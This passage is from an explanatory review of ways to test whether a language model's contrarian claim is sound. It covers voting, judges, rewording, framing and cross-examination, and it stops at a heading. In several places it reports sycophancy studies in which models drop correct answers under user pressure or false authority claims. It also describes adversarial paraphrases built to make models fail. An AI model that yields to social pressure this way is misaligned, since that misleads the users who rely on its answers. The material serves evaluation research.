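| Programs that had to agree, out of eight | Wrong votes corrected, per 100 votes | Right votes spoiled, per 100 votes |
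|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.81 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 2.59 | 0 |
| 7 | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.70 | 0 |

When five programs had to agree, they changed about 5 votes in every 100. About 56% of these changes corrected a wrong answer, 13% replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and the rest swapped one wrong answer for another. All eight programs agreed on a new answer for only eight different questions, which is far too few for the zeros in the last column to show that such changes are safe.

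Sampling eight more ordinary reasoning chains from the same model helped much less. They changed 1% of the votes when five had to agree, and none when seven or eight had to. Asking a different model helped when that model was more accurate, but using that model alone then worked about as well or better.

Ma and Zhang's figures also give a rough idea of how often a stable answer is right. All eight new chains backed the original vote in 48% of all cases, but in only 8.2% of cases where the vote was wrong. Since the vote was right 78.4% of the time, this implies that about 96% of the unanimously confirmed answers were right. Moving from "not a confabulation" to "true" requires this kind of evidence, but these figures cover only contest problems with one short answer that the setters already knew, and none of those answers contradicted expert opinion.

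The programs helped because running code adds information that more reasoning does not. In a smaller comparison, Ma and Zhang either ran gpt-oss-20b's programs or asked the model to predict what the same programs would print. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, while the predictions changed no votes. The gain came from five questions, so its size is very uncertain. For the galaxy paper, Claude could similarly write and run code that recomputes the comparison under a single calibration. The output would depend on the data and not only on what Claude expects, although, as Ma and Zhang note, a program can run successfully and still solve the wrong problem.

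### Training a model to choose

In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a model, AggLM-1.7B, to read the attempted solutions, which a vote cannot do. The model receives a problem and eight attempts, then writes a final solution. It may adopt one of the eight or combine correct parts of several. During training, they rewarded it whenever its final answer matched the known answer.

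The researchers tested the aggregator on eight solutions at a time from Qwen3-1.7B, the small model they had built it from. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of 30 competition problems, from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

| How the final answer was chosen | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
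| One sample | 35.7 | 22.8 |
| Vote over eight samples | 45.9 | 26.7 |
| Highest score from a separate 72-billion-parameter scoring model | 40.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B reads all eight, without special training | 44.9 | 27.9 |
| AggLM-1.7B reads all eight | 50.0 | 32.1 |
| Right answer present among the eight | 61.4 | 44.3 |

Showing a model all the solutions did about as well as choosing the most common answer. Training improved the results, but the gain depended on the mix of problems. When Zhao and colleagues trained only on sets of solutions whose most common answer was wrong, the AIME score was 46.1. Adding half as many sets in which the majority was right raised it to 50.0. A model trained only on sets where the majority is wrong has little chance to learn when the majority is right.

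AggLM-1.7B helped most when the leading answer had few votes. It did no better than majority voting when one answer had a large majority, so it is least useful when a correct idea is outnumbered by a popular error. Training it also required about 40,000 problems with known answers, and contrarian claims don't have known answers. An aggregator trained on maths contests may be unable to identify a good argument about galaxy calibrations.

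Another trained selector, in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), did far better on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Among puzzles with both right and wrong samples, it cut the share of wrong selections from 24.7% under voting to 3.1%. Countdown solutions are easy to check by arithmetic, which may explain much of this success. On grade-school word problems where most samples were right, the selector chose correctly 92.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the vote. A tester who replaces the vote with such a selector therefore gets some questions wrong that the vote gets right.

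### Judges that read the reasoning

A judge is a language model that compares the sampled arguments without special training for the task. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write candidate answers with reasons to 16,278 difficult questions, mostly in science, medicine and logic. The same model then ranked the candidates in groups of eight. Voting within each group picked the right answer 63.82% of the time. Giving more weight to the votes of highly ranked candidates raised this to between 70.82% and 70.95%, and using only the judge's top-ranked answer gave 69.04%.

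Voting may have worked less well here than in ordinary self-consistency, because the model was prompted to consider a different answer option each time to make the candidates more varied. This could have added votes for wrong options. The seven-point gain might therefore be smaller with plain resampling.

The difference between the judge and the vote also depended on how common the right answer was. Where right answers made up more than five-eighths of the candidates for a question, but not all of them, the judge's first choice did 3.2 points worse than the vote. Where they made up less than an eighth, it did 6.0 points better, even though the judge was least reliable on these questions and ranked a wrong candidate above a right one more often than not. A poor judge can still improve on a vote that is almost always wrong, but that is no reason to believe any particular minority answer it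 picks.

An experiment by Ji and colleagues suggests why a contrarian answer would fare badly. They had a judge rank candidates from 713 groups in which right answers were outnumbered. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranked a right candidate above a wrong one, was 0.684 when it was given both answers and reasons, and 0.654 with the answers alone. Most of its ability to rank the candidates therefore didn't depend on the arguments, presumably because it already had an estimate of which answer was plausible. A judge that relies on such an estimate will tend to mark down a conclusion that contradicts the textbooks. The judge did also use the arguments, since its AUROC fell to 0.482 when the researchers attached the reasons to answers they didn't belong to.

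In a separate test on medical questions, five copies of the model answered, read each other's answers and revised their own before a judge chose the final answer. When the most common first answer was wrong and a minority of the copies had the right one, the group still ended on that wrong answer 73% of the time.

In *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, Shu (2026) studied votes that a single ballot could decide. The method was to take seven samples, mark each as right or wrong, and replace one mark with a different model's verdict. On close votes over maths problems, verdicts from the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the accuracy of GPT-4o mini's panel by 24.2 points. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o mini's verdicts lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek's panel by 11.2 points. Under an ordinary vote, in which wrong answers can split, that loss shrank to 0.9 points and was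 not statistically significant. Shu's method needs an answer key, so it wouldn't work on an open question. But the results show that a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on close votes. In one small coding test, a model that was right 87.0% of the time overall was right on only 35.7% of the close cases, where a tester would want its help.

### The surprisingly popular answer

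A majority vote among people can also miss a correct answer held by a minority. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a rule that can pick out a correct minority without an answer key or a judge. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The rule selects the answer that receives more votes than people predicted.

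Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city, and they expect others to agree. The minority who say no usually know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect most people to get it wrong. Suppose the average prediction is 80% yes, but the actual vote is 60% yes. Then "no" has 40% of the votes where people expected 20%, so the rule selects it.

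Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule works under an idealised model of the voters. In their illustration, 90% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would vote yes if it were not. People know both percentages but not which case is true, so their predictions of the vote fall between the two. The actual yes vote is 60%, lower than predicted, which shows that Philadelphia is not the capital. The proof requires a large crowd, and an answer must attract more votes when it is true than when it is false. Voters must also understand this well enough to make sensible predictions. Under these conditions, the rule finds the answer that best fits the crowd's evidence, which may still be wrong if that evidence is misleading.

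In tests on 490 items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was largest for state capitals, at 48%, and was 14% for general-knowledge questions. The tests with art professionals come closest to the problem of contrarian claims. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel recognised this only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and the majority vote counted that shared knowledge once for each person. The new rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

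Repeated samples from one model differ from such a crowd because they all draw on the same stored knowledge, whereas the person who knows about Harrisburg has a fact that the others lack. The nearest equivalent to that person is a chain of reasoning that happens to find a useful step. For the rule to work, that chain would also have to predict that most other chains miss the step, and a model may predict poorly how its own answers would split.

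Ai and colleagues studied the surprisingly popular rule for panels of different language models. They estimated the voters' predictions from how often their answers coincided across many questions, instead of asking for them. Under their assumptions, a majority vote does at least as well on average as the rule. In a simulation with four artificial voters that were right between 60% and 90% of the time, the majority vote scored 85.13% on two-option questions and the rule scored 79.94%. They suggest that language models have less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in people.

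However, their set-up could hardly have shown such a bias, because they shuffled the option labels on every question and estimated the predictions from the labels. The expected vote for an option therefore could not depend on its content, but the Philadelphia example works only because people expect many votes for that particular answer. A fair test would ask a model about common misconceptions many times and have it predict each time how its other answers would split.

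Replacing those predictions with the model's estimate of what experts think would be a mistake, because Prelec and colleagues' proof applies only when a crowd's votes are compared with predictions about that same crowd. Suppose Claude endorses the objection about calibrations in 60% of its samples and estimates that 5% of astronomers would agree. The objection is then far more popular than predicted, but so is every contrarian conclusion that the model favours, true or false.

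## Rewording and reframing the question

Resampling and voting both give the model the same question in the same words. A tester can also change the question and see whether the answer changes. The meaning of the result depends on what the tester changed.

| What the tester changes | Example for the objection about galaxy calibrations | What a well-grounded answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Something irrelevant, such as the wording, the language or the order of the options | "Would the match disappear?" becomes "Would the match vanish?" | Stay the same |
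| The social setting, such as the user's opinion, "are you sure?" or "experts disagree" | "I think these simulators got it wrong." | Stay the same, unless the remark contains information the model lacked |
| The evidence | The tester adds a new comparison that uses a single calibration. | Change, if the evidence is strong enough |

An answer has paraphrase invariance if it survives irrelevant rewording, and framing invariance if it survives changes in the social setting.

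### Errors that depend on one wording

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, show why testing one wording is not enough. In their example, a model asked "Is 3691 a prime number?" wrongly answers no in every sample, but it correctly answers yes to three rewordings, including "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?". Resampling the original question would find a stable answer. However, two samples give 7 and 13 as divisors and a third gives 7 and 19, so a tester who also compared the reasons would have had a warning.

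The mathematics of entropy explains the blind spot. If A is the meaning of the answer and W is the wording, then:

H(A) = H(A | W) + I(A; W)

H(A | W) is the average entropy of the answers within one wording, and the mutual information, I(A; W), measures how much the answer depends on the wording. Suppose a model always says no to four of ten wordings and yes to the other six. The entropy within each wording is zero, but the entropy over all ten is 0.67 nats, none of which would show up from resampling a single wording.

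SAC3 looks for this kind of disagreement in four steps:

1. The model writes ten questions that mean the same as the original.
2. The model compares each new question with the original, and the software drops any that it judges different.
3. The model answers the remaining questions.
4. A model judges whether each new question and answer, taken together, mean the same as the original pair. A match scores 0, a mismatch scores 1, and the average is the suspicion score.

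Comparing question-answer pairs matters because answering "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with answering "no" to "Does 3691 have other factors?". The full method also asks a second model the questions.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, rewording raised the AUROC on questions about prime numbers from 0.659 for plain resampling to 0.994. But every number in that set was prime, and the researchers had written the wrong answers themselves. A model inclined to say yes to the reworded questions would have scored almost as well without being able to recognise a prime. Two sets of 250 general-knowledge questions are a better guide to what rewording adds, because they used the model's own answers. The AUROC rose from 0.742 to 0.813 on one and from 0.705 to 0.772 on the other. The benefit levelled off after about five rewordings.

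Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, designed a version that ordinary chatbot users can run. The user asks a multiple-choice question in ten different wordings and takes the share of responses that give the most common answer as the confidence in that answer. They tested four ways of rewording the question: swapping in synonyms, changing the sentence structure, rephrasing freely and adding detail. On difficult school-science questions, adding detail gave Mistral 7B an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.60 for sampling the original wording. For Llama 2 13B, the figures were 0.78 and 0.75, and the other three methods did worse than sampling the original wording.

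Rewording also caused errors. Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 74% to 60% on the expanded questions. Answers that rewording makes wrong are likely to be unstable, so the method is credited with detecting some mistakes that it created. The Brier score, which penalises both wrong answers and misplaced confidence, was almost the same with expansion (0.509) as with plain sampling (0.511). It is therefore safer to use rewordings to test the answer to the original question than to use them to choose a new answer.

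### Newer models and right answers that change

Newer models are still somewhat sensitive to wording. *Magenta* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the problems of the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination lowered the accuracy of K2-Horizon-375B from 90.0% to 86.7%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family from 80% to 70%. The exam has thirty problems, so the larger model solved one fewer and the smaller model three fewer. With Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, both models solved every problem in both wordings.

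The order and names of the options can matter more. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026), renaming or reordering the options changed between 14% and 30% of the classifications that open-weight language models made from tables. On a fact-checking task, the same edits changed under 7% of verdicts. Some answers would have changed even if the researchers had sent the same request again, so a tester should also measure that rate for comparison.

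Each added rewording also makes a test stricter. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a model trained to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make other models fail. Many answers that were right at first became wrong under at least one of several paraphrases, and this happened with larger models too. Even when rewordings aren't chosen to cause failures, if each one independently has a 5% chance of turning a right answer wrong, five rewordings will do so at least once 23% of the time. A tester should report the share of rewordings that an answer survived, because a single failure means little without the number tried.

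Whether an answer stays the same under rewording can be a poor guide to whether it is correct. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports that rewording changed 74% of the predictions of a medical model that answers questions about X-rays, yet the model's accuracy was 78.7%. If both figures cover the same predictions, at least two-thirds of the correct ones were unstable.

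### Starting the answer with doubt

Another test keeps the question the same and changes how the answer begins. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3 (text-davinci-003, already an old model) answer about 2,000 general-knowledge questions. They then asked the questions again, started each answer for the model with a phrase such as "I am not sure but it could be", and checked whether the rest agreed with the original answer.

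With that opening, the model repeated 88% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones on one question set, and 90% and 43% on the other. Openings that expressed no doubt, such as "It must be", separated right from wrong answers about as well. The best version needed only one extra answer per question and reached an AUROC of 0.746 on the first set and 0.741 on the second, compared with 0.665 and 0.638 for semantic entropy.

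Surviving this test can be weak evidence that an answer is right. In the same figures, only 34.5% of the original answers on the first set were right. Those that survived "I am not sure but it could be" were right about 51% of the time, so nearly half of the stable answers were still wrong.

In experiments on newer models, the user expresses the doubt, and the results conflict. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, found that 14 open models were least swayed by a user who was "not very sure" of a factual answer. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, reports that the models agreed more with a user who sounded unsure. That study compared question endings such as "maybe?" and "right?", so the results may differ because tentative questions and hedged statements affect models differently.

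### When the user states an opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. It matters for contrarian conclusions because people who ask about them often already have a view, and the wording of their question reveals it.

Seo and colleagues asked their models 42,608 factual questions, both alone and with a right or wrong answer suggested. Every model was most accurate with a right suggestion and least accurate with a wrong one. The wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" had the largest effect, cutting average accuracy from 57% to 28% when X was wrong. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert in the area cut accuracy by 16 percentage points.

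A correct suggestion from the user can also improve a model's answer. If an astrophysicist mentions that she suspects the calibrations and Claude then objects to them, the objection may be correct, but the idea was hers. The objection is evidence about Claude's reasoning only if Claude also raises it without the hint or supports it with an argument that can be checked separately.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added the sentence "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]" to trivia questions, with a wrong answer in place of X. This reversed 45–88% of previously correct answers in every model tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro, seven of the eight. In most of the models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert.

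Deferring to a verified source is often reasonable, because expert opinion is evidence. Telling a model that most astronomers accept a result is purely social pressure only if the model already knew that. The tester can check by asking the model in a separate conversation what most astronomers believe. If Claude describes the consensus accurately and still raises its objection when asked neutrally, the reminder adds no new information and shouldn't change its answer.

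### When the user only objects

A user can also challenge an answer without offering another. Laban and colleagues found in 2023 that models reversed 46% of their classifications when asked "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks (cited in Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026, *Are You Sure You're Sure?*). Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied both kinds of pressure in eleven commercial models, most of them with visible reasoning switched off. They replayed a question and the model's answer, added one line from the user, and asked for the verdict again. The control replay omitted that line. The table shows how much more often verdicts changed than in the control, in percentage points, on 240 short moral stories.

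| Model | User states the opposite verdict fairly confidently | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across models, sensitivity to being asked "are you sure?" was almost unrelated to sensitivity to a stated opinion, so a model that keeps its verdict when asked "are you sure?" may still change it when someone states an opinion. The effects were largest on stories where a model's repeated verdicts disagreed. Resampling beforehand would still have missed some weak answers, because Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 17.5 percentage points more often than in the control even on stories where all 21 of its earlier samples agreed.

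The moral stories have no agreed answers, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed calculations in 15% of its control replies and in 70–91% of its replies under most kinds of civil pressure, and 85–94% of the replies with calculations ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without visible work, and a stated opinion made it abandon right answers more often than wrong ones. A tester therefore has to read the reply to tell whether the model corrected a mistake or gave in to pressure.

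Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, measured how often models yield to a user depending on how hard the user's claim is to check. They pushed eight models towards a chosen answer over three turns, with reasoning disabled. The models ended up adopting a wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts and 29.7% of those about logic puzzles where refuting the wrong answer required several clues. On those puzzles, they gave way 35.5% of the time if they could not solve the puzzle and 3.5% if they could. Two of the models were retested with maximum reasoning, and neither gave way on these puzzles.

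Giving way is therefore strong evidence in one setting and weak in another. If a model was initially as likely to be able to solve such a puzzle as not, then after it gives way it is about ten times as likely to be unable to solve it as able. But Llama 3.2 3B abandoned 74% of its correct answers under a similar challenge in another experiment, so its giving way is much weaker evidence. No comparable rates exist for contrarian scientific claims, so the tester should measure them with settled claims from the same field, some true and some false. If the model drops 60% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones after the same remark, then dropping the contrarian claim lowers the odds that it is true by only a quarter.

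### Evidence that should change the answer

The Llama result comes from Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, who also gave models good reasons to change their answers. Four small open models abandoned 17% to 74% of their correct answers when a user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?". The same models corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers when given a reference note with relevant evidence.

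Ma and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B to withstand pressure. On fact-checking questions, it gave up right answers 33 points less often, but corrected wrong answers in response to evidence 49–54 points less often. A model trained this way could pass every framing test because it had become harder to persuade of anything. The trade-off was common but not universal, and prompting can sometimes avoid it. In *SWAY* (2026), prompting Claude Sonnet to reason about counterfactual alternatives brought its sycophancy on debate questions close to zero while it still responded to evidence. Claude Haiku overcorrected and sometimes favored the position opposite the user's.

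A framing test therefore needs at least one change that should change the answer. For the galaxy objection, the tester could supply a new comparison in which the match still holds under a single calibration. Claude should then withdraw the objection or explain what is wrong with the comparison. An irrelevant passage of the same length is a useful control. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) combined such checks in 24 scenarios. In two rounds, 93.8% and 100% of the paraphrases left the model's probabilities nearly unchanged, and real evidence moved them in the expected direction. Ordering still had an effect, so the model was not invariant to every irrelevant change.

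### One claim in four framings

The following example is invented. The claim is that the match between simulated and real galaxies would disappear if astronomers used one calibration throughout. The tester starts 20 new conversations for each of four framings:

- **Neutral:** "With one calibration throughout, would the match disappear?"
- **Believer:** the same question, with "I'm fairly sure it would" added.
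- **Sceptic:** the same question, with "Most astronomers accept the match, and so do I" added.
- **Negated:** "With one calibration throughout, would the match remain?"

Each number below counts the conversations in which the model supports the claim. In the negated framing, that means answering no.

| Neutral | Believer | Sceptic | Negated | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 20 | 18 | 19 | The answer does not depend on these framings. It may be knowledge or a stable error. |
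| 2 | 17 | 1 | 2 | The model repeats the believer's suggestion. |
| 18 | 19 | 3 | 17 | The model defers to the sceptic, or the reminder of the consensus changed its assessment. |
| 18 | 19 | 17 | 3 | The model says yes to whichever statement it reads. |
| 11 | 19 | 2 | 10 | The model has no settled view and follows the user. |

With 20 conversations, small differences can't be distinguished from chance. A model with a 50% chance of supporting the claim in each conversation would support it in 6 to 14 of them about 96% of the time.

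The pattern 18, 19, 3, 17 is the hardest to judge. The tester shouldn't reject the objection just because it vanished, since the model supported it in both framings that contained no opinion. She should read the 17 replies that sided with the sceptic. If they contain a new calculation or a specific flaw in the objection, she can check it. If they only mention what most astronomers think, she has learned that the model defers, and the objection is about as credible as before.

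In the pattern 18, 19, 17, 3, the bias toward answering yes shows up only in the negated question. The model said yes to "would the match disappear?" in 18 of 20 conversations and to "would the match remain?" in 17. Huang and Zhang measure this bias by adding the two shares of yes answers and subtracting one, which gives 0.90 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.75 here, while a consistent model scores zero. Averaging the support for the claim in the two versions gives (0.90 + 0.15) / 2, or about 53%, so the apparent 90% support came mostly from the model's tendency to say yes.

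Without pressure, this bias was at most 6.6 percentage points in either direction in their experiments with moral stories, but pressure usually pushed it towards "no", by as much as 26.4 points. The tester should therefore negate the believer's and sceptic's versions too. Negation is the simplest way to test an answer against a logically related question, and cross-examination uses many more such questions.

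Asking each version of the question in a new conversation keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a misleading conversation can even invert Gemma 3 27B's internal representation of which statements are factual.

### The objection that no paraphrase is neutral

Rewording a question usually changes something that matters, so a changed answer may be a reasonable response to the new question. For example, one question in the study by Yang, Chen and Pitas asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the correct option is saliva in the mouth. The expanded version mentions "enzyme secretion", and two of the wrong options begin with "enzymes". A model that switched to one of them might be following a hint that the paraphrase introduced.

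Some questions are difficult to paraphrase. *Inv-Entropy* (2025), which describes another rewording method, left out items such as "Which of the following statements is true?" and bare mathematical expressions. Technical claims are also hard to reword, because a near-synonym could lose the precise meaning of a term such as "calibration" in astronomy. Having the model check its own paraphrases, as SAC3 does, does little to catch such changes if the model misunderstands the term.

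The neutral version of a question is also only one of many possible wordings. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* found that the same models looked mostly resistant to leading questions under one "neutral" wording and balanced under another. Comparing the believer's version directly with the sceptic's avoids some of this difficulty, provided the two differ only in the opinion they express. The wording of that opinion can still affect the results. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, paraphrasing the weaker kinds of pressure changed their ranking.

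Rewording is still useful, although the objection limits what a single changed answer can show. In the X-ray study, the researchers examined 114 changed predictions from a version of the model trained to be more stable. Only ten came from rewordings that altered the medical question or reversed its sense. The proportion for contrarian scientific claims is unknown, so a specialist should read each rewording that changes the answer before counting the change against the claim. An answer that stays the same under slightly biased rewordings doesn't need this check, as long as some of them lean towards the claim and others against it.

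## Cross-examination and checks of logical consistency

In cross-examination, a tester asks a model about the implications of its claim and looks for answers that conflict with that claim. If the model says yes to both "would the match disappear?" and "would the match remain?", the tester can tell that it has contradicted itself without knowing which answer is right. Almost every claim has implications that can expose a contradiction. A model that made up the claim has no underlying facts to keep its other answers consistent with it.

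### Finding errors without an answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state the general rule. Let P be a relation between questions that people can verify, and let Q be a relation that must then hold between the true answers. If f(x) is the model's answer to question x, the model is consistent when:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

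Suppose we ask a model for the probability that Argentina will win a World Cup and the probability that it will get past the group stage. P is the fact that a team cannot win without getting past the group stage, and Q is the requirement that the second probability be at least as high as the first. If the model gives 50% to winning and 40% to getting past the group stage, we can tell before the tournament that at least one of its forecasts is bad.

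Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays chess better than any human. It scores a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns or castling cannot change who is winning. Yet across 200,000 random positions of this kind, doing so moved the score by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. An algorithm that searched for bad positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. So even a superhuman system occasionally gives inconsistent answers, and a tester who tries only a few questions may miss them.

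They also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases of a question get the same probability. | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities move only one way, such as the 100-metre world record. | 42.0% | 16.0% |
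| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row exaggerates GPT-4's difficulty with complex rules. For an event and its opposite, the two sides of the rule had to differ by more than 0.2 to count as a violation. For the last rule, the researchers took the square root of the difference first, so a difference of just over 0.04 was enough.

In the legal tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. A smaller model, which judged whether cases involved human-rights violations, reversed half of its "no violation" verdicts when the researchers paraphrased the fact it relied on most.

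### Measuring a contradiction by the profit from it

Fluri and colleagues used a different scale for each rule, so their violation rates are hard to compare. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) replaced these scales with the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model's forecasts.

Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that inflation will fall next year (A), a 60% chance that the central bank will cut interest rates (B), and a 70% chance that both will happen. The laws of probability require:

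max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The forecast for "A and B" should lie between 40% and 60%. Each probability can be treated as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. If the model forecasts 70% for "A and B", a bettor can sell it that ticket for 0.70, buy a B ticket for 0.60 and keep the 0.10 difference.

| What happens | Bettor receives for B | Bettor pays for "A and B" | Total profit |
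|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Only A, or neither | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Paleka and colleagues use a market in which prices move as people bet. A bettor who moves the price of a statement from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the statement turns out true, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it turns out false. In the example, the bettor does best by moving the prices of B and "A and B" to about 0.65, which guarantees a profit of 0.011. That exceeds the limit of 0.01, so the forecasts fail the check. The limit is roughly the profit a bettor could guarantee against a model that gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%.

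Forecasts of 80%, 60% and 50% would pass, as would forecasts of 8%, 6% and 5%. Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency still predicts accuracy, using ten rules and eight models, all from 2024 or earlier. They correlated each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Rule | Questions from prediction sites | Questions from news articles |
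|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Limits on P(A and B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

These correlations come from a small set of forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. They also compare forecasters, whereas the astrophysicist has one model and wants to know whether its consistent claims are true more often than its inconsistent ones. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy a rule, but this did not reliably make them more accurate. A forecaster can also satisfy the rules on opposites and paraphrases by answering 50% to everything.

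Training for accuracy can improve consistency, though unevenly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that learned from the outcomes of forecasts. Its consistency violations fell by 15% overall and by 75% for the limits on the probability of "A and B", but it became less consistent about opposites. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) imposes consistency directly, with the aim of keeping the forecasts as accurate as before.

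*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) repeated the comparison with 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models estimated the chances of 14 related events, such as a stock's return the next day falling within a given range. Their ranking by consistency was close to their ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. However, their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the guaranteed profit varied by a factor of about 100.

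In their experiments with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of answers were identical in all five repetitions, yet answers to different questions conflicted, a problem that resampling would have missed. When the researchers asked all 14 questions in one prompt, the conflicts almost vanished. Presumably the model had learned nothing new about the stock but could now make its numbers fit together. This is another reason to use separate conversations. The way questions are asked may also help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reached the more favourable result that most models correctly handle prediction markets whose outcomes exclude or contain one another.

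### Indirect questions about invented references

A model can answer many yes-or-no questions consistently by always saying yes, but open questions are harder to answer consistently by accident. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had each of six models produce 1,000 titles of computer-science papers and books. A web search found no match for 46.8% of GPT-4's titles.

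The researchers then asked the model directly, ten times for each title, whether the work existed. They also tested this indirectly by asking who wrote it in three separate conversations, then having the model judge how much the lists of authors overlapped. The lists should match if the model remembers a real paper, but may differ if the paper is invented, because there are no authors to remember.

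For GPT-4, the indirect question had an AUROC of 0.878 and the best direct question 0.887. For ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, the indirect question did better than any direct one. Combining direct and indirect questions worked best for every model.

The indirect question failed when an invented title resembled a real one. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman as its authors all three times. They wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Claude's objection could pass the same way if it resembles a sound criticism of some other paper. The method also rejected some real papers because the model could not recall who wrote them.

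### A second model as examiner

A second language model can choose the questions. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, use this procedure:

1. The examiner reads a claim and writes questions about it, which the model that made the claim answers.
2. The examiner reads the answers and asks follow-up questions, for up to five rounds.
3. The examiner decides whether the claim is correct.

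In one test, ChatGPT played both examiner and examinee on 1,000 factual questions, and a claim was rejected if it failed at least two of three examinations. Of the rejected claims, 87% were false, and the examinations caught 84% of all false claims. Only 45.6% of all the claims were true, so these figures imply that about 82% of the surviving claims were true. The F1 score, which combines the 87% and the 84%, was 85.4. The best simpler method scored 65.2, which is lower than the score of about 70 that rejecting every claim would have earned.

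Cohen and colleagues credit part of the success to follow-up questions. For GPT-3 on real Google queries, the F1 score was 78.0 with three full examinations and 68.3 without follow-up questions. But a single examination with follow-up questions scored only 68.5, so most of the gain may have come from repeating the examination.

Like the judges that rank sampled answers, the examiner may give a contrarian claim a lower score because of its training, even if the other model's answers are perfectly consistent. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a safer design that breaks a model's explanation into simple statements, writes yes-or-no questions about them and records the answers consistent with the explanation. The result then depends on whether the model gives those answers.

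*PICon* (2026) applies cross-examination to AI agents that play fictional people. If an agent says it has a job, the questioner asks for the company, the job title, the manager's name, the office and the route to work. Each answer adds a detail that the agent has to keep consistent and that someone may be able to look up.

### Four implications of the galaxy objection

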